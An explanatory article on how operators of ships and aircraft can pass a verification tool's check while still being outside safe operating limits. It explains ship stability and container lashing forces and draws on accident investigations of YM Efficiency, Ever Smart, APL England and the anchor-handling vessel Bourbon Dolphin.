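# Staying Within Operating Limits That the Available Tools Cannot Check

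## What an operating envelope is and how operators check it

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which designers have calculated, or testers have shown, that a system works safely. For an airliner, it includes speed, altitude, weight and air temperature. For a cargo ship, it covers how deep the hull floats, how high the weight sits and how much force the hull and cargo lashings have to bear. Makers of automated vehicles define a similar set of conditions, called the operational design domain, in which the automation is meant to work.

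Operators use a verification tool, which may be a program, an instrument, a table or a manual, to stay inside the envelope. This depends on the tool checking the right limit for their situation. Often it does not, and a crew can follow every instruction, pass the tool's check and still be outside the envelope. Most of the well-documented cases involve ships, and ship stability makes a good running example because the arithmetic is short.

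### How a limit comes about

A limit usually starts as a calculation. Designers of an aircraft structure work out the limit load, which is the largest load they expect in service, and multiply it by a factor of safety to get the ultimate load. The US rules for large aeroplanes, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.305 Strength and deformation* (2010) and the paragraph before it, set that factor at 1.5. The matching rule for large helicopters, in the eCFR (the online edition of the same regulations), requires the structure to carry the limit load without permanent deformation and the ultimate load without failing, so a load between the two may deform it permanently but should not break it.

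EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* and the paragraphs that follow it, from the European aviation regulator, prohibit pilots from deliberately exceeding a maximum operating speed. The manufacturer must set that speed far enough below both the design dive speed and the dive speed flown in tests that a crew is highly unlikely to reach either by accident. The design dive speed is a design limit, the most severe condition the designer calculated for. The speeds that test pilots actually flew are tested conditions. The maximum operating speed is an operating limit, the value that operators must not exceed.

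The calculated and tested speeds can differ. The FAA's *FTHWG Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD Recommendation Report* (2020), by a working group of manufacturers and regulators, covers aeroplanes whose flight controls automatically resist overspeed. Designers base the dive speed partly on rare, severe gusts. Test pilots do not meet such gusts, and the protection stops them from diving fast enough to compensate, so they may never reach the intended speed with all systems working normally. The regulations also did not precisely define the demonstrated speed, and manufacturers and authorities had followed different practices. Among other things, the group proposed letting test crews switch off or modify the protection for some tests.

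A ship's limits then need approval from either its flag state, the country where it is registered, or a classification society, a private body that writes technical rules, surveys ships and does some of the state's work on its behalf. The crew receives the approved limits on paper and usually also in software. The main international text is *Adoption of the International Code on Intact Stability, 2008* (2008), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Under this code, every ship carries an approved stability booklet with enough information for the master to operate within the criteria.

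### What lies outside the tested conditions

Performance outside the tested conditions is unknown, not necessarily unsafe. EASA states that the permitted extremes of altitude, temperature, wind and runway slope are those at which the manufacturer showed compliance. An aeroplane might perform well on a steeper runway, but nobody has shown that it does. Similarly, if the manufacturer has not certified the aeroplane for certain icing conditions, the crew may not deliberately fly into them and must leave if it encounters them. The crew can only carry out that second duty if it can recognise those conditions.

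Formulas have tested conditions too. The IMO code contains a formula for how far a ship rolls in waves with the wind on its side. Its tables are based on data from ships less than 3.5 times as broad as they are deep in the water, with a natural roll period under 20 seconds and a centre of gravity within a certain range of heights. The formula will still produce an angle for a broader ship, and nothing about that angle will look odd. For such ships, the code offers scale-model experiments as the alternative.

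It is not always clear where the tested conditions end. For some tankers, one accepted way to prove that the ship would survive damage is to load it closely in line with a condition from the approved booklet. *Damage Stability*, a guidance notice for tankers from the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency, reports that governments at the IMO discussed how far a loading could vary from such a condition and still count, but did not agree on explicit tolerances.

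### Ship stability in brief

A floating ship's weight pulls down through its centre of gravity, G, and buoyancy pushes up through the centre of the underwater part of the hull. When the ship heels (leans over), the underwater shape changes and the upward force moves towards the low side. The horizontal distance between the two lines of force is the righting lever, written GZ. The righting lever multiplied by the ship's weight is the moment that turns the ship upright again.

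For small angles there is a shortcut. The upward line of force keeps crossing the ship's centreline at nearly the same point, the metacentre, M. With K for the keel, the metacentric height is

GM = KM − KG

and the righting lever is roughly GM × sin(angle of heel). The two terms have different sources. KG depends only on the weights aboard and where they are, as the Maritime and Coastguard Agency points out, while KM changes with draught (how deep the ship floats), trim (the difference in draught between bow and stern) and heel.

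At larger angles the shortcut fails, and naval architects draw the whole curve of GZ against heel. The curve rises to a peak, then falls to zero at the angle of vanishing stability. In *Bayesian*, an article about a yacht of that name, the naval architect Andy King describes this as the angle at which a vessel can no longer return upright. Water may get in before the vessel reaches that angle, and King also defines the downflooding angle, at which the first opening that the crew cannot close tight goes underwater.

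The general criteria in the IMO code, as adopted in 2008, are mostly about this curve:

- GM of at least 0.15 m with the ship upright
- a righting lever of at least 0.2 m at some angle of 30° or more
- the peak of the curve at 25° or more, if practicable
- minimum areas under the curve, for instance 0.055 metre-radians up to 30°

These numbers came from comparing ships that had got into trouble with ships that had not, though they look as if they were derived from physics. *Results of the Analysis of Intact Stability Casualty Records and Stability Parameters*, a Dutch government copy of the IMO's explanatory notes on Overheid.nl, describes the comparison. The analysts had data on 166 casualties, mostly ships under 60 metres long, and on ships that operators considered safe. For each parameter, they plotted both groups and looked for the value that best separated them. In one version, this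 was the value at which the share of capsized ships above it equalled the share of safe ships below it. The groups always overlapped, and a threshold high enough that every ship above it had survived would have been too severe to use in practice.

According to the notes, the method was "partly based on intuition", and the committee rounded the results. Some of the "safe" ships below the threshold may have been lucky with the weather, or a single parameter may not have been enough to judge a ship by. The analysts had also included the angle of vanishing stability, but they left it out of the final proposal because its values scattered so widely. So a ship just inside the criteria is not much safer than one just outside. The code itself includes a warning that compliance does not make a ship immune to capsizing.

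### The limit curve and the loading computer

To save officers from checking half a dozen criteria by hand before each departure, naval architects calculate, for each draught and trim, the highest KG at which the ship still meets every criterion. Plotted against draught, these values form a limit curve. The curve can instead show the lowest permissible GM, which is often well above 0.15 m because another criterion is stricter.

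A loading computer is a shipboard program that makes this comparison. *The Loss of the "Bourbon Dolphin" on 12 April 2007* (Official Norwegian Reports, 2008), the report of a Norwegian commission of inquiry, describes one on an offshore anchor-handling vessel. The program took the tank contents from level meters, and the crew typed in everything else, such as deck cargo and the wire on the winches. It then calculated the total weight and centre of gravity, compared GM with the limit curve, and showed a red or green light.

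Suppose a ship has a KM of 8.0 m at its present draught, and the weights entered give a KG of 7.2 m. The limit curve requires a GM of 0.6 m.

| | On the screen | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| KM | 8.0 m | 8.0 m |
| KG | 7.2 m | 7.5 m |
| GM = KM − KG | 0.8 m | 0.5 m |
| Required GM | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Result | pass | fail |

The screen shows a pass with 0.2 m to spare. If the true KG is 0.3 m higher than the value used in the calculation, the ship is outside the limit, but the screen still shows a pass. The higher KG also makes the ship less stable, reducing the righting lever at 10° of heel from about 14 cm to under 9 cm.

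A small discrepancy in stowage can cause an error of this size. On a ship of 10,000 tonnes, 300 tonnes of cargo stowed 10 metres higher than the plan shows will raise KG by 300 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.3 m. The total weight is the same, so the ship floats at the same draught, and an officer who reads the draught marks on the hull will not detect the error.

Shipyards make comparable errors. The builders of the Bourbon Dolphin first calculated the empty ship's centre of gravity at 7.17 m above the baseline. They then did an inclining test, which involves shifting known weights sideways, measuring how far the ship heels and calculating the centre of gravity from the result. The measured height was 7.43 m, and the ship was 392 tonnes heavier than estimated. The error of 0.26 m was nearly as large as the empty ship's GM, which was only 0.29 m. The yard based the final stability booklet on the measured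 figures. For the cargo, however, the program depends on what people enter, although the IMO code also provides for an inclining test in service to verify the GM of a loaded ship.

Classification societies check stability software against common requirements published by their international association, IACS, in *Computer Software for Onboard Stability Calculations* (2017). The surveyor takes at least four loading conditions from the ship's approved papers and compares the program's results with the approved ones. Both calculations use the same input, and GM must agree within 1% or 5 cm, whichever is greater. The test therefore establishes that the program calculates correctly, but not that the cargo weights entered on a given day are right. Both these requirements and IACS (2020), a separate recommendation on loading instruments for hull strength, caution that the program does not replace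 the approved manual and that its results apply only to the ship for which it is approved.

Approval also covers only specific functions. One certificate for a loading program, published by the marine supplier Kongsberg, lists the stability functions it covers: ice accumulation, the general and weather criteria, grain cargoes and two ways of assessing damage. It does not list lashing forces, which are unrelated to whether the ship stays upright. The requirements call for a clear on-screen warning when a loading breaks one of the program's limits, but the program cannot warn about limits that were never programmed into it.

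### The problem in general form

Call the true state of the ship x: every weight and its position, the liquid in the tanks, the wind and the sea. To be within a limit, the ship has to satisfy

g(x) ≤ L

where g is the quantity that does the harm and L is the most of it that the ship can safely take. In the example, g is the height of the centre of gravity and L is 8.0 − 0.6 = 7.4 m.

The operator never has x. What the operator has is an estimate, x̂, and a tool that computes some function h of the estimate and compares it with a stored value, L′. A green light means h(x̂) ≤ L′. Getting from there to g(x) ≤ L takes several assumptions. The tool has to calculate the quantity that matters, so that h includes g. The estimate has to describe the state the ship is really in. Somebody must have worked out L for this way of operating. And the crew has to be able to read whatever g depends on while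 there is still time to act. Each assumption can fail, which gives four gaps:

- Missing check: a limit exists, but the tool in use does not calculate it.
- Wrong condition: the tool gives a verdict on a condition other than the one the crew is operating in, like the KG of 7.2 m above.
- Unassessed condition: the crew operates in a normal way for which nobody ever worked out a limit.
- Unreadable quantity: a limit exists, but nobody can measure or interpret the quantity in time.

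A missing check and a check of the wrong condition can overlap. The Official Norwegian Reports explain that the crew of the Bourbon Dolphin could not, in principle, use the limit curves when the vessel had a list (a steady lean to one side), which is common in anchor handling. The program could still draw a righting lever curve for the listing ship, but the crew then had to compare it with the criteria themselves. This would be a missing check if the crew noticed that the limit curves did not apply, and a check of the wrong condition if they did not notice.

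The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. A margin, meaning a distance kept from the limit to allow for what is not known exactly, helps when x̂ is slightly wrong. It does not help when the calculation leaves out a quantity, and it can make things worse. The IMO code sets minimum values for GM and no maximum, but advises against very high ones, because a very stiff ship rights itself abruptly and the accelerations strain the cargo and its lashings. A crew that adds GM to stay well above the minimum may be moving towards another limit that it cannot check.

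A designer needs to assess any loading condition that has not been assessed, because the crew cannot supply a missing limit by being careful. Such conditions are not rare. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency says the IMO's guidelines on tankers were introduced partly because operators had loaded ships in ways that the approved information did not include, and some of those ships had no means of verifying that they would survive damage.

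### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about these gaps comes from accident investigators, who reconstruct the state of the ship or aircraft and publish what they find. This often means redoing the calculation that the crew's tool did or should have done. In Britain, the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) does this work for ships. Under its governing regulations, which King quotes, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to determine liability or apportion blame.

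The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's way of sorting its conclusions suits this purpose. Its report *Loss of containers overboard from YM Efficiency* (2020) lists factors that contributed to the accident separately from those that only increased risk, then sets out what the ship's managers have changed since. Some inquiries also cover liability, as the Norwegian commission on the Bourbon Dolphin did in the last section of its chapter on causes and responsibility.

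Investigators are called in only when something has gone wrong. If a ship crosses a limit in calm weather while the screen shows a green light, it arrives on time and no one investigates. This leaves a large gap in what investigators know, and the same gap troubled the people who set the stability criteria.

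## When the planning software leaves out the check: container ships

The container ship YM Efficiency left Kaohsiung, Taiwan, for Sydney on 13 May 2018. Its stability met the IMO criteria, and the chief mate, the officer in charge of cargo, had completed the cargo checklist. Shortly after midnight on 1 June, while steaming slowly into a gale off New South Wales, the ship rolled heavily for a minute or more. Container stacks behind the accommodation block collapsed, 81 containers fell overboard, and another 62 were damaged.

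The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that several of those stacks had been outside the ship's limits since it left port. A program on board could have shown this, but nobody ran it, and the cargo planners ashore did not have it.

### The forces on a container stack

A container is a steel frame with thin corrugated walls, and its four corner posts carry the weight of everything stacked on top. Fittings called twistlocks join each container to the one below. Diagonal steel bars tie the lower part of the stack to the ship. When the ship rolls, three forces can break this arrangement:

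- Corner-post compression: the weight above, plus the extra load from the ship's motion, presses down through the posts.
- Racking: the sideways pull of the upper containers pushes the frame of the lowest one out of square.
- Lifting: as the stack tips towards the low side, the corners on the high side pull upwards against their twistlocks.

A higher GM increases these forces because the ship swings back faster. For a roll of φ radians and a roll period T, a container at height h above the axis of the roll has a peak sideways acceleration of roughly

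g sin φ + hφ(2π/T)²

The first term is gravity pulling the container down the sloping deck, and the second comes from the ship's rolling motion. The roll period T is roughly proportional to 1/√GM, so the second term grows roughly in proportion to GM. YM Efficiency had a GM of 1.09 m and a roll period of about 20 seconds. At a roll of 25°, a container 25 m above the axis would undergo about 4.2 m/s² from gravity and 1.1 m/s² from the rolling motion. A GM of 1.61 m would raise the second figure to 1.6 m/s² and the total by about a tenth.

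The order of the containers can matter much more. Suppose a stack has eight containers, each 2.9 m tall. Four weigh 16 tonnes each and four weigh 6 tonnes each.

| | Heavy containers below | Heavy containers on top |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 4 | 16 t each | 6 t each |
| Tiers 5 to 8 | 6 t each | 16 t each |
| Total weight | 88 t | 88 t |
| Weight × height, added up | 789 tonne-metres | 1,253 tonne-metres |

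For the same sideways acceleration, the tipping moment is 59% greater with the heavy containers on top, although the stack weighs the same.

Removing weight from a stack can also increase the forces on it, contrary to what an officer might expect. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the loss of 42 containers* (2020) includes an example from Gard, a marine insurer, in which the forces go up when a 21-tonne container replaces a 30-tonne one at the bottom of a stack. This happens because the bottom container does more to hold the stack down than to tip it.

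### What a cargo securing manual limits

SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, requires crews to stow and secure containers according to an approved cargo securing manual. For 40-foot containers, YM Efficiency's manual allowed a racking force of 150 kilonewtons (kN), a lifting force of 250 kN and a corner-post load of 848 kN. One kilonewton is about the weight of 100 kg. The twistlocks had a minimum breaking load of 500 kN, twice the allowed lifting force. The limits on racking and corner-post load had no such safety factor.

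One of the two ways to comply was to follow the tables in the manual, which gave a maximum weight for every slot and every stack in each bay (a section across the ship). The manual had tables for a GM of 1.00 m and 1.61 m, so at 1.09 m the stricter table applied. In the bays that later collapsed, it allowed at most seven tiers of high-cube containers, which are 9 feet 6 inches tall instead of the standard 8 feet 6 inches.

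The other way was to stow the containers differently and check by calculation that the forces stayed within the limits. The manual advised against putting heavy containers on light ones but allowed some deviation, without stating how much. Planning thousands of containers from tables is very slow, so in practice compliance depended on the calculation.

The ship also had a design stack weight, a limit that protected the deck and hatch covers. The limit was 80 tonnes for a stack of 20-foot containers and 110 tonnes for a stack of 40-foot ones.

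### How the plan reached the ship

The ship's manager, Yang Ming, drew up the first plan at its stowage centre in Keelung, Taiwan. Planners there worked from forecast bookings and did not yet have final container weights. Their version of the planning software had no lashing calculation, which works out the forces on the containers and the gear that secures them.

The plan then went to planners employed by the terminal in Kaohsiung, not by Yang Ming. They entered the verified weights as containers arrived and adjusted the plan for any that were late or missing. Yang Ming told the ATSB that the plan went through a stack weight check before it reached the ship. The terminal's software had no lashing calculation either.

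The ship received the plan by email about two hours before arrival. The chief mate had stood watch from 04:00 to 08:00 and was resting from 12:00 to 14:00, so he had little chance to study it before the ship berthed at 14:48. The terminal planner gave him the file at about 15:15, and loading started at 16:00. He had about 45 minutes to find any faults in a plan for 881 containers and have them corrected.

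The ship's program, TSB Supercargo, did include a lashing calculation. But the chief mate and the master both told investigators they did not know how to set it up and use it, and the ATSB found no evidence that anyone had trained them. Masters usually supervised newly promoted chief mates until they were confident with the checks. This chief mate had about eight years' experience in the role, so the master did not supervise him, and assumed the plan was fine because the chief mate had not asked for help.

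Even if the chief mate had run the calculation, he would have had trouble acting on it. Bay 52 was empty on arrival, so the terminal could have changed the loading order there fairly easily. But in bay 56, five tiers from Shanghai were already in place, and nearly all the containers due to go on top were heavier than those directly below. To reverse the order, the cranes would have had to take the Shanghai containers off and reload them. The program could not suggest a better arrangement, so he would have had to work by trial and error, and each move could have broken another rule, such as one on separating dangerous goods. The ATSB thought it unlikely that he had enough influence to hold up the loading while he did this.

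Yang Ming argued that it could not check lashing forces ashore because weights changed and containers arrived late or not at all. This argument is partly convincing for the centre in Keelung, but much less so for the terminal, where the planners had the verified weights. The ATSB found that several other major operators already calculated lashing forces ashore, and that some included them in planning from the start.

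### A pass on one limit and a failure on another

After the accident, Yang Ming ran the ship's own program on the plan, and the ATSB verified the plan, the container weights and the force limits used. The table compares some of the results with what the chief mate had checked in port.

| Quantity | Limit | Value in the plan | Checked in port? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | at least 0.70 m | 1.09 m | yes |
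| Bending of the hull | 100% | 69% | yes |
| Design stack weight | 80 t or 110 t | no stack over | yes |
| Lifting force, bay 52 | 250 kN | 592 kN (237%) | no |
| Lifting force, bay 56 | 250 kN | 655 kN (262%) | no |
| Corner-post load, bay 52 | 848 kN | about 1,250 kN (147%) | no |
| Corner-post load, bay 56 | 848 kN | about 1,290 kN (152%) | no |

Both lifting forces were above the 500 kN at which a twistlock might break. The program found 18 places in the two bays where the lifting force was over the limit, and at eight of them it was more than double the limit.

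The stack weight check could not have detected any of this, because it adds up the weights without regard to their order and so gives the same result for both stacks in the earlier example. The name may have added to the confusion, since the manual's tables also contained maximum stack weights, which allowed for lashing forces and could be lower than the design stack weight. Every high-cube stack in bay 52 was over the maximum in the tables, but none was over the design stack weight, and the program displayed a warning only for the latter. The user had to run the lashing calculation to detect the other problem.

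On the completed checklist, the vertical distribution of weight was marked as complying with the lashing system's recommendations, although nobody had calculated the forces. The dangerous goods were also marked as complying with the rules, but investigators found ten unresolved conflicts between containers that should have been further apart.

The classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping, had approved the loading computer for hull strength and certain aspects of stability. It had not approved the cargo-planning and lashing functions, and its rules did not require it to. Its approval of the cargo securing manual covered format and required content, not whether any particular stowage was acceptable. The ship did not have the optional certificate that would have covered the manual, the securing equipment and the computer together.

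The scope of a loading program's approval can matter even when the crew runs the program. On another container ship, the Annabella, whose cargo collapsed in the Baltic in 2007, a programming error went unnoticed partly because the approval had not covered the container and lashing modules.

The planners ashore had software that could not check the lashing forces. The chief mate had a tool that could calculate them, but without training he made much the same checks as the planners had.

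### Whether the missing check mattered, and why the ship rolled

The lashing calculations assumed a roll of no more than 25.1°. The bridge instrument that records the largest roll angles showed about 29° to starboard and 28° to port. Nobody could confirm that the ship reached those angles that night, but they fit the officers' accounts. A stack that complied with the manual might therefore have failed too.

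The pattern of losses suggests that excessive forces caused the collapse. All the losses were in bays 52 and 56, where the calculated forces were far over the limits. Elsewhere, the forces exceeded the limits only in a few places in bay 48, which lost nothing. The containers within limits came through the same roll almost undamaged. The comparison is imperfect because stacks near the stern undergo larger accelerations. But the lashing equipment was in good condition and most of the declared weights were accurate, which leaves few other explanations.

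The ATSB could not establish why the ship rolled. The master believed a freak wave had hit it. Other ships nearby had recorded nothing unusual, but the wave buoys took readings only every ten minutes or every hour and could have missed one. Synchronous rolling, in which waves arrive in time with the ship's own roll, was highly unlikely because the ship was meeting waves every 11 to 12 seconds and had a roll period of about 20 seconds.

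Parametric rolling was harder to exclude. As a long wave passes along a container ship, the underwater shape of its wide, flared ends changes, and GM rises and falls. If this happens about twice in each roll, the ship rights itself strongly when it is leaning over and resists weakly as it swings through upright, so each roll is larger than the last. In a simple model, the roll angle φ obeys

φ″ + 2ζω₀φ′ + ω₀²(1 + ε cos ωₑt)φ = 0

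where ω₀ is the ship's natural roll frequency, ωₑ is the frequency at which it meets the waves, ζ is the damping and ε is the fraction by which GM varies. Small rolls grow most readily when ωₑ is twice ω₀, provided that ε is more than about 4ζ. The waves do not need to push the ship sideways, so this can happen with the bow pointing straight into them. A ship moving slowly also has less damping, so a master who slows down to reduce pitching may make parametric rolling more likely.

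YM Efficiency was heading into the waves at about 3 knots. The waves were between 229 m and 262 m long, close to the ship's own length of 256.5 m. These conditions favoured parametric rolling. However, parametric rolling also requires a roll period of about twice the time between waves, which would have been 22 to 24 seconds, and the ship's was about 20. The ATSB judged that this condition was not met and that there was insufficient evidence of parametric rolling. It remains possible, because the gap is only 10% to 20% and the investigators calculated both periods instead of measuring them aboard. The ship did not record its own motion, and no rule required it to.

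Yang Ming changed its planning without an answer to this question. It now requires lashing checks both ashore and on board. It also introduced regular training for planners and ship's officers, with an exam for trainee planners, and installed the same class-approved lashing software ashore and on YM Efficiency and its sister ships. In its online record of the problem, ATSB (2020) accepted the shore checks as a practical way to stop unsafe plans from reaching ships at a late stage.

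### Ever Smart: a warning without a response

An earlier accident suggests that having the software ashore is not enough. The Ever Smart, a British-registered container ship, lost 42 containers in the North Pacific on 30 October 2017, seven months before the YM Efficiency accident. The MAIB found that the planners ashore had the same version of the loading software as the ship, including the lashing calculation.

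The chief officer used the program, which calculated that three force limits could be exceeded in each of the two outermost stacks of bay 70, at the stern. It put one of the forces at 250% of its limit. The numbers turned grey to indicate this, but he found no problem with the plan, and the ship sailed. The MAIB concluded that the warnings "were not acknowledged or were ignored", but did not determine which.

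As on YM Efficiency, the total stack weights were acceptable. The outer stack where the collapse probably began was at only 62% of its maximum weight. But its upper containers were too heavy, and it contained high-cube containers stacked eight high, where the manual allowed only standard ones. The extra wind lashings that the manual called for on these stacks were also missing, probably because the lashing bars were too short for the taller containers.

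The ship had rolled no more than 12°, well below the angle assumed in the calculations. The MAIB attributed the collapse to a combination of the stowage, the lashings and the ship's motion, including violent vibration at the stern as the bow slammed into the waves. The calculated overload was therefore one of several causes. Like the ATSB, the MAIB thought it unreasonable to expect ship's officers to correct a plan with so many faults. It recommended that the operator train its shore planners to use the software and to understand why the force limits matter.

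### APL England: a calculation for the wrong containers

ATSB's *Loss of containers overboard from APL England* (2022) describes how the ship lost 50 containers off Sydney on 24 May 2020. When it left China, the planning software had shown nine lashing forces at 102% to 107% of the limit. The master and chief mate saw these results but accepted them because they expected the forces to fall as fuel and ballast changed during the voyage.

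The program showed no error for how the containers were stowed in bay 62, at the stern. Vertical steel rails called cell guides held the lower containers in place. The program's calculation used standard-height containers and counted any container whose base was inside the guides as fully supported. The bay actually held seven tiers of high-cube containers, which the manual did not allow. The extra height raised the fifth tier by 1.2 m, so only about 0.3 m of each container in that tier was inside the guides, instead of about 1.5 m. The two tiers above were locked to these almost unsecured containers. All 42 containers in the top three tiers came loose, and 16 went overboard.

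The program had the information it needed to detect this. It drew high-cube containers taller on the screen and marked them with a dark triangle, but did not use their height when checking how far the guides supported them. A company procedure from April 2020 described a pop-up message that would direct users to the manual's rules on these containers, but the message did not appear on the APL England's system.

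The calculation also used the strength of new lashing equipment, with a safety factor of two to allow for wear. Corrosion had thinned some of the steel plates that anchored the lashings from 25 mm to less than 5 mm, which weakened them far more than the safety factor could cover. The ATSB found that the corrosion contributed to the losses.

| | YM Efficiency | Ever Smart | APL England |
|---|---|---|---|
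| GM on departure | 1.09 m | 0.95 m | 1.69 m |
| GM assumed for the stowage | 1.61 m | 0.7 m | up to 1.5 m |
| Largest roll reported | nearly 30° | 12° | about 25° |
| Largest roll assumed | 25.1° | well above 12° | 21.4° |
| Lashing calculation | not run | run, up to 250% of a limit | run, up to 107% of a limit, but with the wrong height in bay 62 |

The operator, APL, later limited how many high-cube containers its ships could load in bays with cell guides, and revised its manuals to match. The ATSB closed the issue as adequately addressed (ATSB, 2022).

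The APL England also had a separate tool for detecting dangerous rolling. The officers were supposed to use it at least once a watch in bad weather, but did not. When the ATSB put the conditions into the tool's formulas, the result fell in the range where parametric rolling was possible, and only a large change of course or speed would have taken the ship out of that range. The formulas do not include wave height, so they would give the same warning in a moderate sea, where any rolling would be much milder.

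### What a lashing calculation leaves out

A correct lashing calculation with accurate weights covers only some of the forces at sea. Lashing@Sea, a three-year research project by shipping companies, governments, classification societies and equipment makers, measured accelerations, vibration and lashing loads on five ships. According to the MAIB, the project's 2009 report identified two effects that the rules did not explicitly include. The hull flexes when it hits steep waves, which increases the accelerations. Neighbouring stacks can also knock into each other if gaps open between them, which concentrates the load on the stiffest one. The researchers thought this contact, starting from one overloaded or badly lashed stack, was the most likely reason whole bays collapse.

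The researchers also noted that IMO guidelines leave parametric rolling and slamming out of the conditions designers plan for, because crews are expected to avoid them. Crews may not be able to tell when they need to, since more than half of the 158 seafarers who answered the project's questionnaire said they could not always get a good impression from the bridge of the loads building up on the cargo. The researchers recommended motion sensors, but eight years later the Ever Smart had only an instrument that showed the angle of roll.

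Sensors can at least show what happened. The CMA CGM G. Washington lost 137 containers in the North Pacific in January 2018. Its motion monitoring system recorded parametric rolling, which the MAIB considered almost certainly the cause of the 20° rolls. The system did not prevent the accident, and the ship's managers and the manufacturer later improved how it presented advice to masters in bad weather.

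### How often ships exceed the limits

Port inspections give some idea of how many ships sail without following their securing manuals and have no accident. The ATSB reports that in 2019, after a large container loss in the North Sea, inspectors in Rotterdam checked 69 ships at random and found that 36% had not secured their containers as their manuals required.

The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) inspected 208 ships in 2020. AMSA's *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin* (2021) reports that stacks were over the maximum weight in 6% of cases and that many crews struggled to show that they understood their manuals well enough. A stack weight check would miss the kind of overload that YM Efficiency had.

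Losses are much rarer. According to a survey of shipping companies reproduced by the MAIB, ships lost an average of 612 containers a year from 2014 to 2016, not counting incidents in which 50 or more were lost. The industry carried about 130 million loaded containers a year. The survey relies on companies to report their own losses, but even a large undercount would leave the risk on any one voyage very small. Most crews that exceed a lashing limit will therefore lose no containers and never find out that they exceeded it.

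YM Efficiency's officers had some warning. In January 2018, with the same master and chief mate aboard, bad weather off Queensland damaged about 15 of the ship's containers. Australian inspectors found irregularities in the container weights and their distribution, mostly in the forward bays where the damage was. Four months later, the ship loaded in Kaohsiung without a lashing check.

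## When the tool checks a different condition from the real one

On YM Efficiency, nobody ran the lashing calculation. Operators can also be misled by a correct result when it applies to a different situation. The first case is an anchor-handling vessel whose limit curves were meant for supply ships. The second is an airliner whose landing computer used a weaker tailwind than the real one, and the third is a space shuttle hit by a block of foam hundreds of times larger than anything engineers had used to calibrate their damage model.

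All three tools relied on assumptions that their users never entered, such as how soon a pilot will apply reverse thrust or the largest projectile an equation is valid for. The full result of such a calculation is "within the limit, if these assumptions hold", but the screen usually shows only "within the limit".

### How a chain heels an anchor-handling vessel

The Bourbon Dolphin was six months old when it capsized west of Shetland on 12 April 2007. It was helping to move the drilling rig Transocean Rather and was laying the last of the rig's eight anchors in about 1,100 m of water. The Ministry of Justice and the Police's *Report on the loss of the "Bourbon Dolphin"* (2008), a press release on the Norwegian commission's findings, reports that eight people died and seven survived.

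To lay an anchor, a vessel takes the end of the mooring chain over its stern and pulls it out along a planned route. By late afternoon, wind, waves and current had pushed the Bourbon Dolphin about a kilometre off its route, towards another of the rig's mooring lines. The towmaster, who directed the vessels from the rig, told it to head west, away from that line. On the new heading, the chain pulled on the vessel more from the side.

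In the commission's model, the chain left the stern at about 38° from the vertical. For a tension T, the heeling moment is then roughly

M = (T cos 38°) y + (T sin 38° sin α) h cos θ

The first term comes from the chain pressing down on the stern at a distance y from the centreline. The second comes from the chain's sideways pull. Here α is the angle between the chain and the vessel's fore-and-aft line, seen from above, h is the height of the chain above the propellers, and θ is the angle of heel. If the chain runs straight astern, α is zero and so is the second term. At an α of 60°, 87% of the horizontal pull acts sideways.

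Steel posts called towing pins rise from the deck near the stern and hold the chain in place. The chain was between the starboard pins, about 0.6 m to the right of the centreline. Shortly before the capsize, the crew lowered the inner starboard pin, apparently to make the vessel easier to manoeuvre. Witnesses disagreed about whether the towmaster had suggested this. The chain whipped across the deck and hit the outer port pin.

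At the average tension of 126 tonnes, the chain pressed down with about 100 tonnes. This load acted 0.6 m to starboard, producing a moment of 60 tonne-metres that counteracted the vessel's slight list to port. The commission put the new point of contact at 2.5 m to port, where the same load produced 250 tonne-metres in the opposite direction. Lowering one pin therefore added about 310 tonne-metres of heeling moment to port, even with the same tension and heading.

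The vessel leaned to port by as much as 30°, according to several witnesses, and righted itself after about 15 seconds. Its starboard main engines stopped, which made it harder to steer out of danger. A few minutes later, it leaned over again and capsized.

### The heeling calculations

The commission simulated the chain tension in that day's conditions. The tension averaged 126 tonnes and mostly varied between 80 and 180 tonnes as the waves passed, with extremes of 35 and 240. The commission then calculated how far the vessel would list if the tension stayed constant. The main calculations assume that the crew was using a roll reduction tank, a partly filled tank in which moving water dampens the ship's rolling but also makes the ship less stable.

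| Angle of the chain (α) | 126 t, before the pin was lowered | 126 t, after | 180 t, after | 180 t, after, roll tank empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 2.3° | 6.7° | 8.9° | 7.3° |
| 40° | 4.3° | 8.9° | 11.7° | 9.9° |
| 60° | 5.8° | 10.4° | 13.9° | 11.8° |

The danger lies in how little righting lever remains after subtracting the chain's heeling effect, even though none of these angles looks like a capsize. At 126 tonnes and a chain angle of 40°, the vessel could still right itself from a heel of up to about 34°, which fits its recovery from the first lurch. At 180 tonnes and 60°, almost no righting lever remained. The commission gives 35 mm in one passage and 12 mm in another, and a wave could easily have overcome either.

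Emptying the roll tank reduces the calculated list at 180 tonnes and 60° by only about two degrees, but the commission judged that the vessel would then have had enough stability to survive. It concluded that the tank must have been in use, as the first officer had testified. The "probably" in the press release seems more accurate, because the commission took 180 tonnes as the highest tension, while the simulation produced peaks of 240. The first officer also remembered the winch display showing 330 tonnes just before the capsize, although the rig's winch recorded no more than 180 and the commission warned that uncalibrated winches can be very inaccurate.

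### What the red or green light covered

A green light on the vessel's loading computer meant that GM was above the limit curve, which the naval architects had drawn up under the rules for supply ships. A supply ship's main stability problem is the position of the cargo on deck and in its tanks, and it does not normally have a chain pulling its stern sideways.

The curves were also calculated for a vessel floating upright. The Bourbon Dolphin had a list of slightly less than 5° before the crew lowered the pin, so in principle they could not use the curves.

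To check stability with a list, the crew would have had to do part of the work by hand:

1. Enter the current contents of the tanks, the wire left on each winch drum and the load from the chain.
2. Have the program draw the curve of righting levers for the listing vessel.
3. Read off the height of the curve, the angle of its peak and the areas under it.
4. Compare each value with the stability criteria.

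The program read the tank levels automatically, but the crew had to enter everything else and update it during the operation. The chain tension could more than double within a single wave. Even a perfect check would only have shown whether the vessel met the general criteria for an undamaged ship. Neither the IMO nor Norway had specific stability requirements for anchor handling, and British and Danish authorities told the commission that they had none either.

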